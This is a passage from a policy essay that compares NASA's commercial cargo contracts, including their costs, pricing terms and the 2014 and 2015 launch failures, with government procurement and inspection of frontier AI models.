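Zapata, an analyst at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, also compared delivery costs per kilogram. In 2017 dollars, NASA paid about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, compared with $272,000 on the Shuttle. These figures count failed flights as delivering no cargo and exclude development costs. The comparison is rough because the Shuttle also carried a crew, but its cost of two to three times as much per kilogram is in line with the more careful reading of the Falcon 9 estimates.

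Competition from Falcon 9 also seems to have lowered the price of United Launch Alliance's Atlas V, which NASA had long used to launch large science missions. United Launch Alliance is a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that the price of the basic Atlas V fell by roughly $20 million per launch after Falcon 9 became eligible to compete in 2013. To compare prices over time, NASA's analysts excluded extras that particular missions needed, such as larger nose cones and additional boosters. NASA also chose Falcon 9 for four science missions at an average launch cost of $95 million, compared with $160 million for its 20 Atlas V launches.

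This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the contracts under which NASA bought launches. The fall in price also would not have repaid NASA's investment on its own. NASA paid three companies $716 million under COTS, and at a saving of $20 million per launch, it would take about 36 launches to recover that. The effect still matters for the precedent, because NASA gained from the new supplier even when it bought from the old one.

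### When the government is the only buyer

Critics say the model works less well when only the government wants the product. Zapata places projects on a spectrum from "traditional" to "commercial", and having NASA as the only customer moves a project towards the traditional end. A company with one customer has to recover its whole investment from that customer, so it will want more money in advance or higher prices later. NASA's disappointing results with lunar landers and spacesuits fit this pattern. The Space Review cites the inspector general's conclusion that private industry was not mature enough to explore the Moon with so little funding and oversight.

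Defenders can reply that station cargo also had only one customer. Hackler wrote in 2014, when both companies were already making deliveries, that NASA was still the only buyer of deliveries to low Earth orbit. But the companies also sold launches to customers outside government. Falcon 9 could carry a commercial satellite as well as a Dragon, so SpaceX could spread the rocket's cost over many buyers, and only the capsule depended on NASA.

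Much of the objection still holds after this reply, because COTS did benefit from private demand, which came from the neighbouring market for satellite launches. A government that wants to copy the programme should therefore find out which parts of the product somebody else would pay for. If nobody else would pay for any of it, The Space Review's proposal may be more suitable. The government would pay a fixed price and refund perhaps half of any costs above it. A company that overspent would lose its profit but might avoid bankruptcy, though it would still have only one customer.

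### How much a government counts for in AI

NASA was a major source of money for SpaceX in its early years. It had paid the company $858 million by the end of fiscal year 2012. SpaceX spent less than $800 million from its founding in 2002 through the end of its 2010 fiscal year, according to figures from its chief executive, Elon Musk, in *Private Rocket Price Check*. The periods differ, so these figures do not give NASA's exact share of the company's income, but they suggest that SpaceX could hardly ignore what NASA wanted.

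SpaceX has since found other customers. The US government as a whole provided 25.2% of its revenue in 2023 and 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). Most of the company's $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025 came from Starlink (Fortune, 2026). This is roughly what Congress hoped for when it made outside customers a condition of anchor tenancy. But the government's need for SpaceX has not shrunk. The company launched all five American cargo and crew missions to the station in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

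In AI, the government's share is much smaller. The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 with several frontier developers, including OpenAI, were worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). If the Pentagon spent the entire $200 million in one year, the sum would be:

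$200 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.004, or 0.4%

Government agencies also buy AI in other ways, including through cloud companies, so their total share of OpenAI's revenue is probably higher. But even ten such agreements would come to only 4%, if agencies spent all the money in a single year. Agencies would have to pay OpenAI more than $10 billion a year to match the US government's 2025 share of SpaceX's revenue.

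Private investment in data centres is larger still. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. The COTS payments totalled $716 million, about 0.1% of that amount.

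The timing also differs. NASA paid SpaceX and Orbital before Dragon or Cygnus existed, while OpenAI was already selling its models to consumers and businesses when it signed with the Pentagon. The companies in the Genesis Mission pledged far more in tools and credits than one round of the mission's federal grants was worth, so they do not need the government's money to get started.

A small customer can still have some influence. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in a part of Amazon's cloud designed for government work, and adapting how a model is delivered must cost far less than developing one. Modest government demand may be enough to justify changes in delivery, but it is much less likely to determine what the next frontier model can do.

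### Competing for compute

When NASA ordered cargo flights in 2008, it gave two companies a reason to build spacecraft that would otherwise have had no customer. A government that orders compute today instead competes with private companies for chips, electricity and data centres. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Sixteen months of those payments would about equal the $20 billion that NASA planned to spend on commercial cargo and crew transport through 2024.

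Suppliers can add capacity, but data centres and power connections take time to build. Until these are built, extra government demand mostly raises the price or takes machines away from other customers. A fixed public budget also buys less compute whenever private demand raises the price. NASA did not face this problem with Dragon, because nobody else was trying to book the same flights to the station.

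Governments also find it hard to make the long commitments that persuade suppliers to build. Even NASA, which can sign anchor contracts for several years, depends on Congress to provide the money. A supplier may prefer a private customer that can commit larger sums more quickly. But a government is unlikely to go bankrupt, so it could be an attractive customer if investors began to doubt the AI companies' ability to pay.

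Public land and electricity may give a government more influence than its budget does. Where developers have money but cannot find enough power or suitable land, governments could offer a site in return for computing time, much as Oak Ridge did. They would then be more like landlords than anchor customers. If private demand fell sharply, companies with idle machines might compete for steady public orders, as launch companies once did.

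### Where a government could still be the anchor

To be an anchor customer, a government needs to be a large part of the demand for a particular product, as NASA was for cargo capsules. It does not have to provide a large share of the company's total revenue. Governments might be anchor customers for a few AI products.

Classified data centres are an obvious candidate for an anchor customer arrangement, because defence and intelligence agencies are almost the only organisations that need them. A government can set the requirements for the building, staff and networks, but with so few other customers it should expect to pay most of the cost. It would be the anchor customer for the facility but an ordinary buyer of the chips, the most expensive equipment inside, because private companies want them too.

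**High-security hosting** looks more like COTS. It means running models on machines secure enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. AI developers, and banks and drug companies with valuable data, have their own reasons to want this protection, but they may not want to pay for the first and most expensive facilities. A government could commit to using the facilities and pay the companies building them as they meet milestones. One milestone might be that a team of expert attackers tries for several months to extract the weights and fails.

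**Domestic open-weight models** would suit a government that wants to run a model itself without relying on a foreign supplier. A developer that publishes its weights has fewer ways to charge for them, so it might build the model only if a government orders it. Few governments could afford a frontier model, but a somewhat less capable one may be good enough for many public services. Other organisations could use the published weights without contributing to the cost, so the purchase would partly be a subsidy.

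**Verification tools** would let outsiders check claims about AI, such as which model a data centre is running or whether a developer has kept to an agreed limit on training. Companies have little reason to buy tools for checking themselves, so governments would probably be the main customers at first. Governments could also create private demand by requiring developers to use the tools, which NASA could not do with cargo capsules. The tools would probably cost far less to develop than a frontier model, so a budget the size of COTS might pay for a lot of development.

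The anchor-customer part of the NASA precedent does not predict how government buying will affect frontier models and general-purpose compute. NASA's payments and orders for station cargo were large enough to turn two companies into working suppliers. Frontier developers already have customers and investors who spend far more than any agency has offered, so a government that buys from them gets little say in what they build. The precedent is still useful for specialised products that private buyers want but will not pay to develop, and high-security hosting is probably the closest match.

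## What the government buys and how the price moves

NASA's price per kilogram rose when it went from two cargo companies to three in 2016. This counts against part of premise 3 of the argument from precedent, that a government gets lower prices by having several suppliers. In AI, the premise seemed to hold in 2025, when competing developers offered their models to federal agencies for $1 or less. A year later, usage-based charges had begun to replace those offers.

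### Buying a result

A government that buys a system owns it and has to run and repair it. When it buys a service, the company commits to delivering an agreed result. As CSIS points out, the two sides have to keep dealing with each other for as long as the service lasts. Hoar, of The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space, compares buying a service to renting, because the customer pays according to use and avoids a large upfront payment.

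A service is not necessarily cheaper over its lifetime, because the company has to recover its equipment costs and will charge for the risks it takes. CSIS notes that cloud computing costs have been rising for several years, even though supporters promoted the cloud as a way to save money.

A government buying a service at a fixed price has to describe the result clearly enough for both sides to agree on whether the company delivered it. This is easiest when the buyer can measure the result, the need changes slowly, and one supplier's result can replace another's. Cargo delivery meets all three conditions fairly well. NASA assumed that the station would need 15,000 kg of pressurised cargo (carried inside the cabin) a year, and it could weigh what arrived.

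Weight alone did not fully describe what NASA needed. The first Dragon could carry up to 3,310 kg, but through 2017 it carried an average of only 1,569 kg in its cabin, largely because bulky items filled the space first. For CRS-2, NASA therefore required 3.44 cubic metres of usable space for every 1,000 kg of pressurised cargo. It also required companies to hand over urgent experiments within three to six hours of landing, compared with the 48 hours that CRS-1 had come to allow. NASA could correct its original description because the station still needed much the same things several years later.

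### The terms of the cargo contracts

Under both CRS contracts, NASA has a standing agreement with each company and buys flights through task orders. Each flight has a fixed price that covers loading, launch, delivery, and the return or disposal of cargo. Under CRS-2, the price is usually lower if NASA orders several flights from the same company in one year.

Under CRS-2, NASA guarantees each company at least six flights. The three contracts together cap NASA's orders at $14 billion, but budget estimates from 2016 put the likely cost at $6.3 billion for 21 flights through 2024, less than half the cap.

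NASA pays for each CRS-2 flight in seven instalments as the company meets milestones. It pays at most 80% of the price before launch, and the company forfeits the final payment if the cargo does not arrive. Under CRS-1, NASA could also withhold at least 20% after a failure, but the cargo was uninsured. NASA lost $51 million of it on an Orbital flight in 2014 and $118 million on a SpaceX flight in 2015. CRS-2 companies must buy up to $100 million of insurance to cover such losses.

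An "on-ramp" clause lets NASA reopen the competition for flights beyond the guaranteed six, and both new and existing companies can bid. CRS-1 had a similar clause, but NASA never used it.

A fixed price protects NASA if a company's costs rise, but it also lets the company keep the savings if its costs fall. Sierra Nevada planned to launch its first two missions on a version of the Atlas V with a list price of $175 million. At the time, companies were proposing launches on newer rockets for roughly $90 million to $120 million. If Sierra Nevada switched to one of these, it would keep the difference unless NASA used a clause that allows it to renegotiate. When SpaceX first used a previously flown booster on a cargo mission, in December 2017, NASA accepted extra services instead of a lower price.

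### How much the price rose

The NASA Office of Inspector General compared the two rounds by dividing the total cost by the cargo that the craft could carry:

CRS-1: $5.93 billion ÷ 93,800 kg = about $63,200 per kg

CRS-2: $6.31 billion ÷ 87,900 kg = about $71,800 per kg

This is a rise of 14%. *NASA Will Pay More for Less ISS Cargo Under New Commercial Contracts* (Foust, 2018) reported the increase. Its title is accurate for total upmass, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the unit.

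| | CRS-1 | CRS-2 (2016 estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 31 | 21 | −32% |
| Average cost per flight | $191.3 million | $300.6 million | +57% |
| Total capacity | 93,800 kg | 87,900 kg | −6% |
| Cost per kg of total capacity | $63,200 | $71,800 | +14% |
| Pressurised capacity | 79,200 kg | 78,800 kg | −0.5% |
| Total cost per kg of pressurised capacity | $74,900 | $80,100 | +7% |

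NASA wanted fewer, fuller flights because the crew spends hours catching and unloading each spacecraft. The increase in price per flight therefore exaggerates how much worse the deal became. The per-kilogram figures are all lower than what NASA paid per kilogram of cargo that arrived, because they include unused space and the two failed flights. This helps explain why Zapata's estimates were higher.

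The CRS-1 total also excludes the $684 million NASA paid SpaceX and Orbital for development under COTS. The CRS-2 estimate does include the cost of preparing and certifying spacecraft for the station, for which NASA had awarded about $700 million by the end of 2017. Adding the COTS payments to the CRS-1 total raises its price to about $70,500 per kg and reduces the increase from CRS-1 to CRS-2 to about 2%. The totals also don't appear to be adjusted for inflation, so the real price may have fallen slightly.

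By this calculation, NASA paid about the same in both rounds. That is still disappointing for premise 3, because the second round had more suppliers, two of which had years of experience. By late 2017 NASA's budget staff had found a way to lower the price to $68,800 by grouping flights to get the discounts companies offered for several missions a year. These savings came from giving one company more work at a time, which is harder when NASA divides the flights among three.

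### Why SpaceX charged more

The average combines opposite price changes at the two original suppliers. SpaceX's price per kilogram rose about 50% from its last CRS-1 flight, while Orbital ATK's fell about 15% from its own. SpaceX had started from a much lower cost, averaging $152 million per CRS-1 flight compared with $263 million for Orbital ATK.

SpaceX told the auditors that NASA's added requirements meant redesigning Dragon's interior to provide 30% more usable space, flying longer missions, loading and unloading faster, and buying insurance. The company also had to quote a price before it knew whether NASA would choose the old Dragon or the new one, which might have meant keeping two production lines open. It offered smaller discounts because it had fewer flights to sell.

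SpaceX also said it understood its costs better after several years of deliveries. This suggests its CRS-1 price was partly a guess, and that the guess was low. A buyer who treats a new supplier's first price as the normal price may therefore not expect a later increase, even one the supplier never intended at the start.

Weak competition may also have contributed, although the auditors do not list it among the causes. Five companies bid for CRS-2. NASA eliminated Boeing and Lockheed Martin because their proposals did not meet its technical requirements, then gave contracts to the other three. SpaceX won a contract despite having the highest evaluated price of the three, though it also had the best technical score and could not have known that every remaining bidder would win.

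### Orders without competition

NASA had another chance to use competition each time it ordered a flight. Both CRS contracts require it to let all contracted companies compete for every task order unless an exception applies. NASA used exceptions for all 31 CRS-1 flights and the first eight CRS-2 flights, so the companies did not compete for them.

NASA relied on two exceptions to competition. One covers orders needed to meet the guaranteed minimum, and the other covers work that only one company can do, such as bringing cargo back intact. The auditors considered the first reasonable. But the guarantee makes competition rare by design. With three companies guaranteed six flights each, NASA had committed 18 of the 21 flights it planned through 2024, leaving only three to compete for. The auditors calculated that extending the station's life to 2028 could add up to 19 more flights.

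NASA's science missions are a useful comparison because approved launch companies compete for each one. The price of an Atlas V for these missions fell by roughly $20 million after Falcon 9 arrived. Price therefore seems to depend less on the number of suppliers than on whether they can lose the next order. The guarantees in the cargo contracts had a purpose, since a company is unlikely to build a spacecraft without some assurance of work, but NASA gave up much of its bargaining power by offering them.

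### How agencies buy AI

AI developers do not need guaranteed government orders, so agencies should find it easier to make them compete. It is less certain whether agencies can compare prices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that agencies often bought AI as a service, partly because models need continuous testing and can become less accurate over time.

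Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed about pricing found AI costs hard to understand. The Army received proposals to license targeting software for a new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The licences would have cost more than $500 million a year in total, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and began looking for a cheaper arrangement. A licence of this kind costs the same however much the vehicle is used, whereas NASA pays nothing for a cargo flight until it orders one.

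Army officials working on another programme told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running. Buyers also struggle to predict what cloud services and computing power will cost in later years, so an agency may buy an AI system and then be unable to afford to keep using it.

The result is also difficult to describe. Because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly, it first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements. Officials later found they could not hold the companies to their weekly deliverables, and have since been adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, told GAO that universal tests of AI do not yet exist because the services are so varied and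 complex.

In July 2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These were "other transactions" like those NASA used for COTS. They were for prototypes, but such agreements can lead to larger production orders. GAO warns that other transactions risk reducing accountability and transparency.

The headline value of these agreements is a poor guide to price because it is a ceiling, the most the government may spend, like the $14 billion for CRS-2. CRS-2 also had a guaranteed minimum and a fixed price for a defined delivery, so outsiders could work out a cost per kilogram. Nobody can work out a comparable figure from a ceiling of $200 million for advanced AI capabilities.

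### The one-dollar offers and what followed

Civilian agencies got simple prices. In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, launched a programme called OneGov to use the agencies' combined buying power. That August it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year and Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year. The government technology news site FedScoop describes Anthropic's offer as $1 per user.

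GSA credits the AI offers with saving $1.4 billion. The figure is hard to interpret because the actual saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. An agency that would have bought 1,000 licences at full price saved the difference, but one that gave a chatbot to 50,000 people only because it was nearly free did not save the full price of 50,000 licences.

The offers covered access to a product but not the other costs identified in GAO's interviews, such as infrastructure, testing, and experts who can judge the results. They also gave agencies no assurance about the price in the second year, when staff would already have built the tools into their work. For the companies, the offers were probably marketing. OpenAI has said that more than a million government employees gained access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements.

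All three offers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) describes the deal that replaced the first. Agencies now pay OpenAI half the normal rate per token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. There is no minimum purchase, and OpenAI waives its licence fee of $15 per user per month. State, local and tribal governments can also use the deal.

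Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). It then charged by the token, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase, even though it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Google's $0.47 offer lasted until 15 November, when the company extended its agreement again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA's own platform, USAi, gives agencies access to several companies' models. It was free until September, but agencies now have to pay for it (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

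An agency that pays by use does not have to buy a licence for an employee who rarely opens the chatbot. GSA chose usage pricing for USAi because it expected most employees to use the platform only lightly. But usage pricing also makes the bill harder to predict. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a complaint by the research firm Gartner that suppliers are not open about how they calculate token use. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

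The new deals also differ from the cargo contracts in how they set prices. NASA knows the dollar price of a CRS-2 flight when it signs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have announced discounts from their normal rates, which can rise. If OpenAI doubled its rate for a new model, an agency with a 50% discount would pay as much per token as customers without a discount had paid for the old one. Competition from other developers is the agency's main protection against this.

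The AI companies' pricing resembled SpaceX's in that the first price was low and the second was higher. But SpaceX raised its price partly because NASA wanted a better service and partly because it had learned what the work cost, while the AI companies' first prices were probably closer to free samples than to estimates of cost. Agencies could see that these offers would end, whereas NASA had less reason to expect an increase from a company that was already flying.

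### Kilograms, tokens and changing models

NASA can compare its two rounds of cargo contracts because it could measure deliveries in kilograms under both. The unit did not change when SpaceX replaced its spacecraft and began reusing its rockets between 2012 and 2024.

Rented compute is sold in a unit that is almost as stable. An agency can specify the type of chip, the number of hours and how often the machines must be available, as Oak Ridge does when it divides time on Lux into node-hours. A chip still does as much work in an hour after faster chips come out. Another company with the same chips can provide the same service, so competing offers are fairly easy to compare.

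A token is a poor equivalent of a delivered kilogram. It measures how much text a model processes, and two models may use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job, which one of them may do badly. NASA withholds money when cargo fails to arrive, but an agency that pays by the token pays for wrong answers too, and may not notice them. A closer equivalent would be a finished piece of work, such as a correctly assessed benefits claim. The agency would then need a reliable way to check the assessments, which could take a lot of staff time.

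The models also change quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models.

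At that pace, the growth over a given number of months is 2 raised to the power of (months ÷ 3.6).

| Period | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 months | about 3 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times |
| 27 months, the length of OpenAI's new deal | about 180 times |
| 8 years, from the award of CRS-2 to its planned end | about 100 million times |

Trends of this kind are unlikely to continue as far as the last figure, which would mean that a model could do a task that takes a person more than a million years. A longer time horizon also does not make a model proportionately more valuable to an agency that mostly uses it to summarise letters. But even if progress slowed sharply, an agency signing an eight-year contract today could not describe the model it would want in the final year.

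Such a contract would have to define its product, and each way of doing so has a serious drawback. If it named a particular model, the agency would soon be paying for an obsolete one. If it set a minimum level of ability, the cheapest models might meet it within a year or two, and at a fixed price the supplier would keep the savings, as Sierra Nevada could have done with a cheaper rocket. If it required the supplier's newest model, the service would stay current, but the supplier would decide what the agency received and probably what it cost. GSA staff already test new versions to see whether they are worth their often much higher prices.

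Some agencies have turned to shorter commitments. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, told a forum in August 2026 that the department uses shared government contracts so that it can concentrate on individual task orders, with prices fixed for six months at a time (Bennet 2026, *Agencies Rethink AI Acquisition Strategies as Tech Outpaces Traditional Contracting Timelines*). Chaudhry believes that models' abilities double every seven months, which is slower than METR's estimate. Even so, he says market research from six months earlier "is no longer relevant by the time you write a contract" (GovCIO Media & Research, *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*).

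Like CRS, this is a standing contract with separate task orders, but on a much shorter cycle. It suits AI better than a long fixed price would, because the department can change supplier or model twice a year and knows what it will pay in the meantime. A new contract would take far longer to set up. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award.

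An agency that uses a shared contract has to accept its terms, though. The Federal Emergency Management Agency once used an existing contract to buy AI for disaster planning because a new one would have missed the agency's deadlines. Officials then found they could not require the company to run tests after the award. Short agreements also expire often, and an agency that relies on a tool may be in a weak position each time it renegotiates.

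An on-ramp clause, which lets an agency add new companies to an existing contract, would probably be more useful in AI than it was to NASA. New cargo craft take years to build, so NASA lost little by leaving the CRS-1 clause unused. In AI, a new company may take the lead within months. A GSA official compared today's developers to the search engines of the early 2000s, most of which Google overtook. Without an on-ramp clause, an agency would be stuck with the companies already on its contract even if a newcomer overtook them.

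Agencies can also try out AI suppliers before making large purchases, which NASA could not do with spacecraft. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several companies and tested their products before buying more. If agencies repeat such tests for each important order, they can keep suppliers competing after the first contract, which NASA did not do with cargo.

NASA's experience with cargo prices applies only partly to AI. Having several suppliers did not lower NASA's price, because NASA guaranteed them most of the flights and never made them compete for an order. A government buying AI can expect the same result if it guarantees work in this way, but it has less need to, since AI developers already have other customers. Fixed prices suit rented compute reasonably well because the unit is stable, but they don't suit long contracts for model access, because models change too quickly for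 either side to specify years ahead what the government is buying.

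## Inspection: what the customer may see and refuse

When NASA paid contractors to build the Shuttle, it approved their designs, managed the schedule and owned the result. A company that sells cargo flights at a fixed price expects to make those decisions itself, so NASA gave up much of its control when it began buying flights. Launch failures in 2014 and 2015 tested how well NASA could manage without that control. A government that buys access to an AI model usually has even less control, and the model can do far more than a cargo capsule.

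### Insight and oversight

Insight is the right to see what a contractor does, for example by attending its reviews, watching its tests and reading the results. Oversight is the power to approve or refuse what the contractor does. NASA's engineers may learn through insight that a rocket engine's pumps keep failing, but they need oversight to stop the company from flying the engine.

The NASA Office of Inspector General describes three ways in which NASA divides these powers:

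| | Traditional development | Launches for science missions | Station cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the vehicle | NASA | Company | Company |
| What NASA approves | All designs | The rocket, through certification | The spacecraft's safety near the station |
| Formal risk rating | Payload | Payload and rocket | None |
| NASA decision on launch day | Yes | Yes | No |

The station programme deliberately chose the lighter approach. In 2008 NASA classed cargo flights as "on-orbit delivery services" instead of launches, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Response to SpaceX's June 2015 Launch Failure* (2016). This classification made the companies responsible for the flights' success and greatly reduced NASA's technical checks before each launch.

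Lighter inspection costs less because approvals take staff time on both sides and slow down design changes. An agency that dictates a design would also find it hard to hold the company to a fixed price when the design causes trouble.

### Where NASA kept its power to refuse

The cargo companies design and launch their own vehicles. Before each flight, NASA's engineers assess the rocket using test results, design changes and reviews of earlier flights. If they are not satisfied that the cargo will be safe, NASA can delay the mission without penalty. It can also keep essential or irreplaceable items off a risky flight.

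NASA's requirements become much stricter for operations near the station. The agency must approve each spacecraft's compliance with 444 requirements, including those for cabin air and the navigation system that guides the craft in. Responsibility for investigating accidents also depends on location. The company leads the investigation if its craft fails before reaching a "joint operations point" with the station, and NASA's own accident policy applies only once the craft is close.

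This division is sensible because a failed launch destroys cargo that NASA can usually replace, while a collision with the station could kill the crew.

### Orbital's failure in October 2014

On 28 October 2014, Orbital launched its third contracted cargo mission from the Virginia coast. About 15 seconds later, a pump feeding liquid oxygen to one of the rocket's two main engines exploded. The blast damaged the other engine, and the rocket fell back towards the launch pad. Safety staff triggered its self-destruct system just before it hit the ground. No one was hurt, but the accident destroyed $51 million of NASA's cargo and did about $15 million of damage to the pad.

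A Soviet programme had built the engines in the early 1970s for a Moon rocket. The American company Aerojet Rocketdyne modified them for Orbital, which ran them at higher power than their designers had planned. NASA's *Orb–3 Accident Investigation Report* (2015) traces the explosion to the pump's spinning rotor, which shifted and rubbed against stationary parts until friction started a fire. The reviewers could not settle on one underlying cause and considered a fragile design, debris in the pump and a machining defect all credible, alone or in combination. Orbital blamed a defect from the original manufacture.

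Engines of this type had already failed on American test stands in 2011 and in May 2014. In 2012, NASA's own engineers had identified a lack of rigorous testing under launch conditions as a risk. NASA discussed the risk with Orbital and accepted it, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Response to Orbital's October 2014 Launch Failure* (2015).

NASA engineers put the chance of losing the mission at "50/50". Yet the station programme rated the engine risk as "low" and the mission's overall risk as "elevated but acceptable". Senior officials expected about one in six typical cargo flights to fail. The NASA Office of Inspector General could not tell whether those officials had understood how much riskier the engineers considered this flight.

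Proprietary restrictions limited what NASA could learn about the pump, which came from Orbital's supplier. But Orbital and Aerojet Rocketdyne also knew too little about the engine's design and past failures, so access to their files would have been of limited help. NASA's engineers already knew enough to be worried, but the agency had no consistent way to turn their worry into a decision, such as demanding more tests or asking Orbital to run the engines at lower thrust. NASA's reviewers warned that the assessments made before each launch could give "a false sense of security".

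### SpaceX's failure in June 2015

Eight months later, on 28 June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 was 139 seconds into its flight when the oxygen tank in its upper stage burst. Struts inside the tank held bottles of the helium that kept it under pressure. Investigators believe that an eye bolt at the end of one strut snapped, releasing a bottle. The bottle was much lighter than the liquid around it, so it shot upwards and struck the top of the tank, and the rocket went from normal flight to failure in less than a second.

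NASA lost $118 million of cargo, including a spacesuit and one of two docking adapters that the new crew vehicles needed. The Dragon capsule survived the initial explosion and kept transmitting until it dropped below the horizon.

SpaceX concluded that a defect in the metal of a strut was the most probable cause of the 2015 launch failure. Musk told reporters that the strut's material was certified to handle 10,000 pounds of force but had failed at 2,000, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases summary of investigation into SpaceX's 2015 launch failure* (2018). NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) instead lists a defect in the metal, damage during manufacturing and incorrect installation among several equally credible explanations.

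The main technical finding was that SpaceX had made a design error. It had used an industrial-grade bolt in a critical place, in extreme cold, without testing it properly or allowing the fourfold safety margin that the manufacturer advised. This called SpaceX's own engineering into question, whereas a defective bolt would have suggested that the company needed to check its supplies more carefully.

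NASA's reviewers knew the Falcon 9 well because of a different contract. The agency's Launch Services Program, which buys rockets for science missions, had already booked one for an ocean-monitoring satellite. The cargo programme benefited from that contract's stricter terms, which gave NASA the right to accept or reject SpaceX's findings and repairs.

SpaceX's own investigation was less independent because eleven of the investigation board's twelve voting members were SpaceX employees, and the person responsible for the launch led it. The NASA Office of Inspector General called the investigation transparent, since government observers had access to the data, but questioned the conflict of interest. NASA did not publish a summary of its own findings until March 2018.

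### Flying again, and what CRS-2 changed

In July 2015 SpaceX expected to fly again that autumn (*CRS-7 Investigation Update*, 2015). Its rocket returned in December with commercial satellites, and cargo deliveries resumed on 8 April 2016, over nine months after the CRS-7 failure. Orbital resumed deliveries about 13 months after its own failure by launching its Cygnus on another company's rocket. Orbital's rocket needed new engines and took nearly two years to return.

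NASA had the right to assess Orbital's rebuilt rocket in detail. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had not done so by September 2015, six months before the planned first flight. NASA intended to limit its losses by putting only nonessential cargo on board. The plan was reasonable for that flight, but NASA would not have learned from it whether the rocket was fit for more valuable cargo later.

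CRS-2 gave NASA a clearer right to review subcontractors' designs, parts and processes. The companies must also show how changes to a rocket or capsule affect its safety margins. But NASA rejected a recommendation to put a number on each mission's risk, even though vague ratings had hidden the disagreement over Orbital's engines.

More oversight might have prevented one or both failures. The Launch Services Program had lost only two of 86 missions over 20 years, while two of the first 22 cargo flights failed. The comparison is unfair to the cargo companies because their vehicles were new. Officials had expected one flight in six to fail, which would have meant losing three or four of the 22. Light inspection was a defensible choice for food and spare parts because another flight could replace them.

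Light inspection is harder to defend when people are on board. In February 2026 NASA gave its most serious mishap classification to the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which returned without its crew. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. Isaacman is rebuilding NASA's engineering staff and moving from insight back towards oversight (Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*).

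### Keeping track of changing software

SpaceX's way of writing software also made NASA's safety checks harder. NASA traditionally sets all the requirements first, documents how each part meets them, and tests the whole system at the end. SpaceX builds a working version early, then keeps testing and changing it. This can expose mistakes sooner, but it left NASA without the full documents it needed to check that each change still met the station's safety rules.

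The NASA Office of Inspector General dates these concerns to 2014. In February 2017, a SpaceX operator using an uncertified software tool made an error that caused a Dragon to break off its approach to the station. The Dragon arrived safely a day later. By October, NASA's reviewers had found that SpaceX had made significant progress.

SpaceX also changed its rockets often. In September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on the ground after the company changed its fuelling procedure based on incorrect modelling and without extensive testing. Each time a supplier improves its product, some of the customer's earlier inspection goes out of date.

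### What a government can inspect in AI

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some frontier models before release. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its AI institute access to major new models before and after release. Companies enter such agreements voluntarily, and the agreements do not allow the testers to block a release.

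Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. These can be frank, as when Anthropic, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), treats its model as having reached one of the company's risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But the supplier chooses most of the tests and writes the account, so a card has the same weakness as an investigation by SpaceX employees.

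State laws are adding outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California already requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

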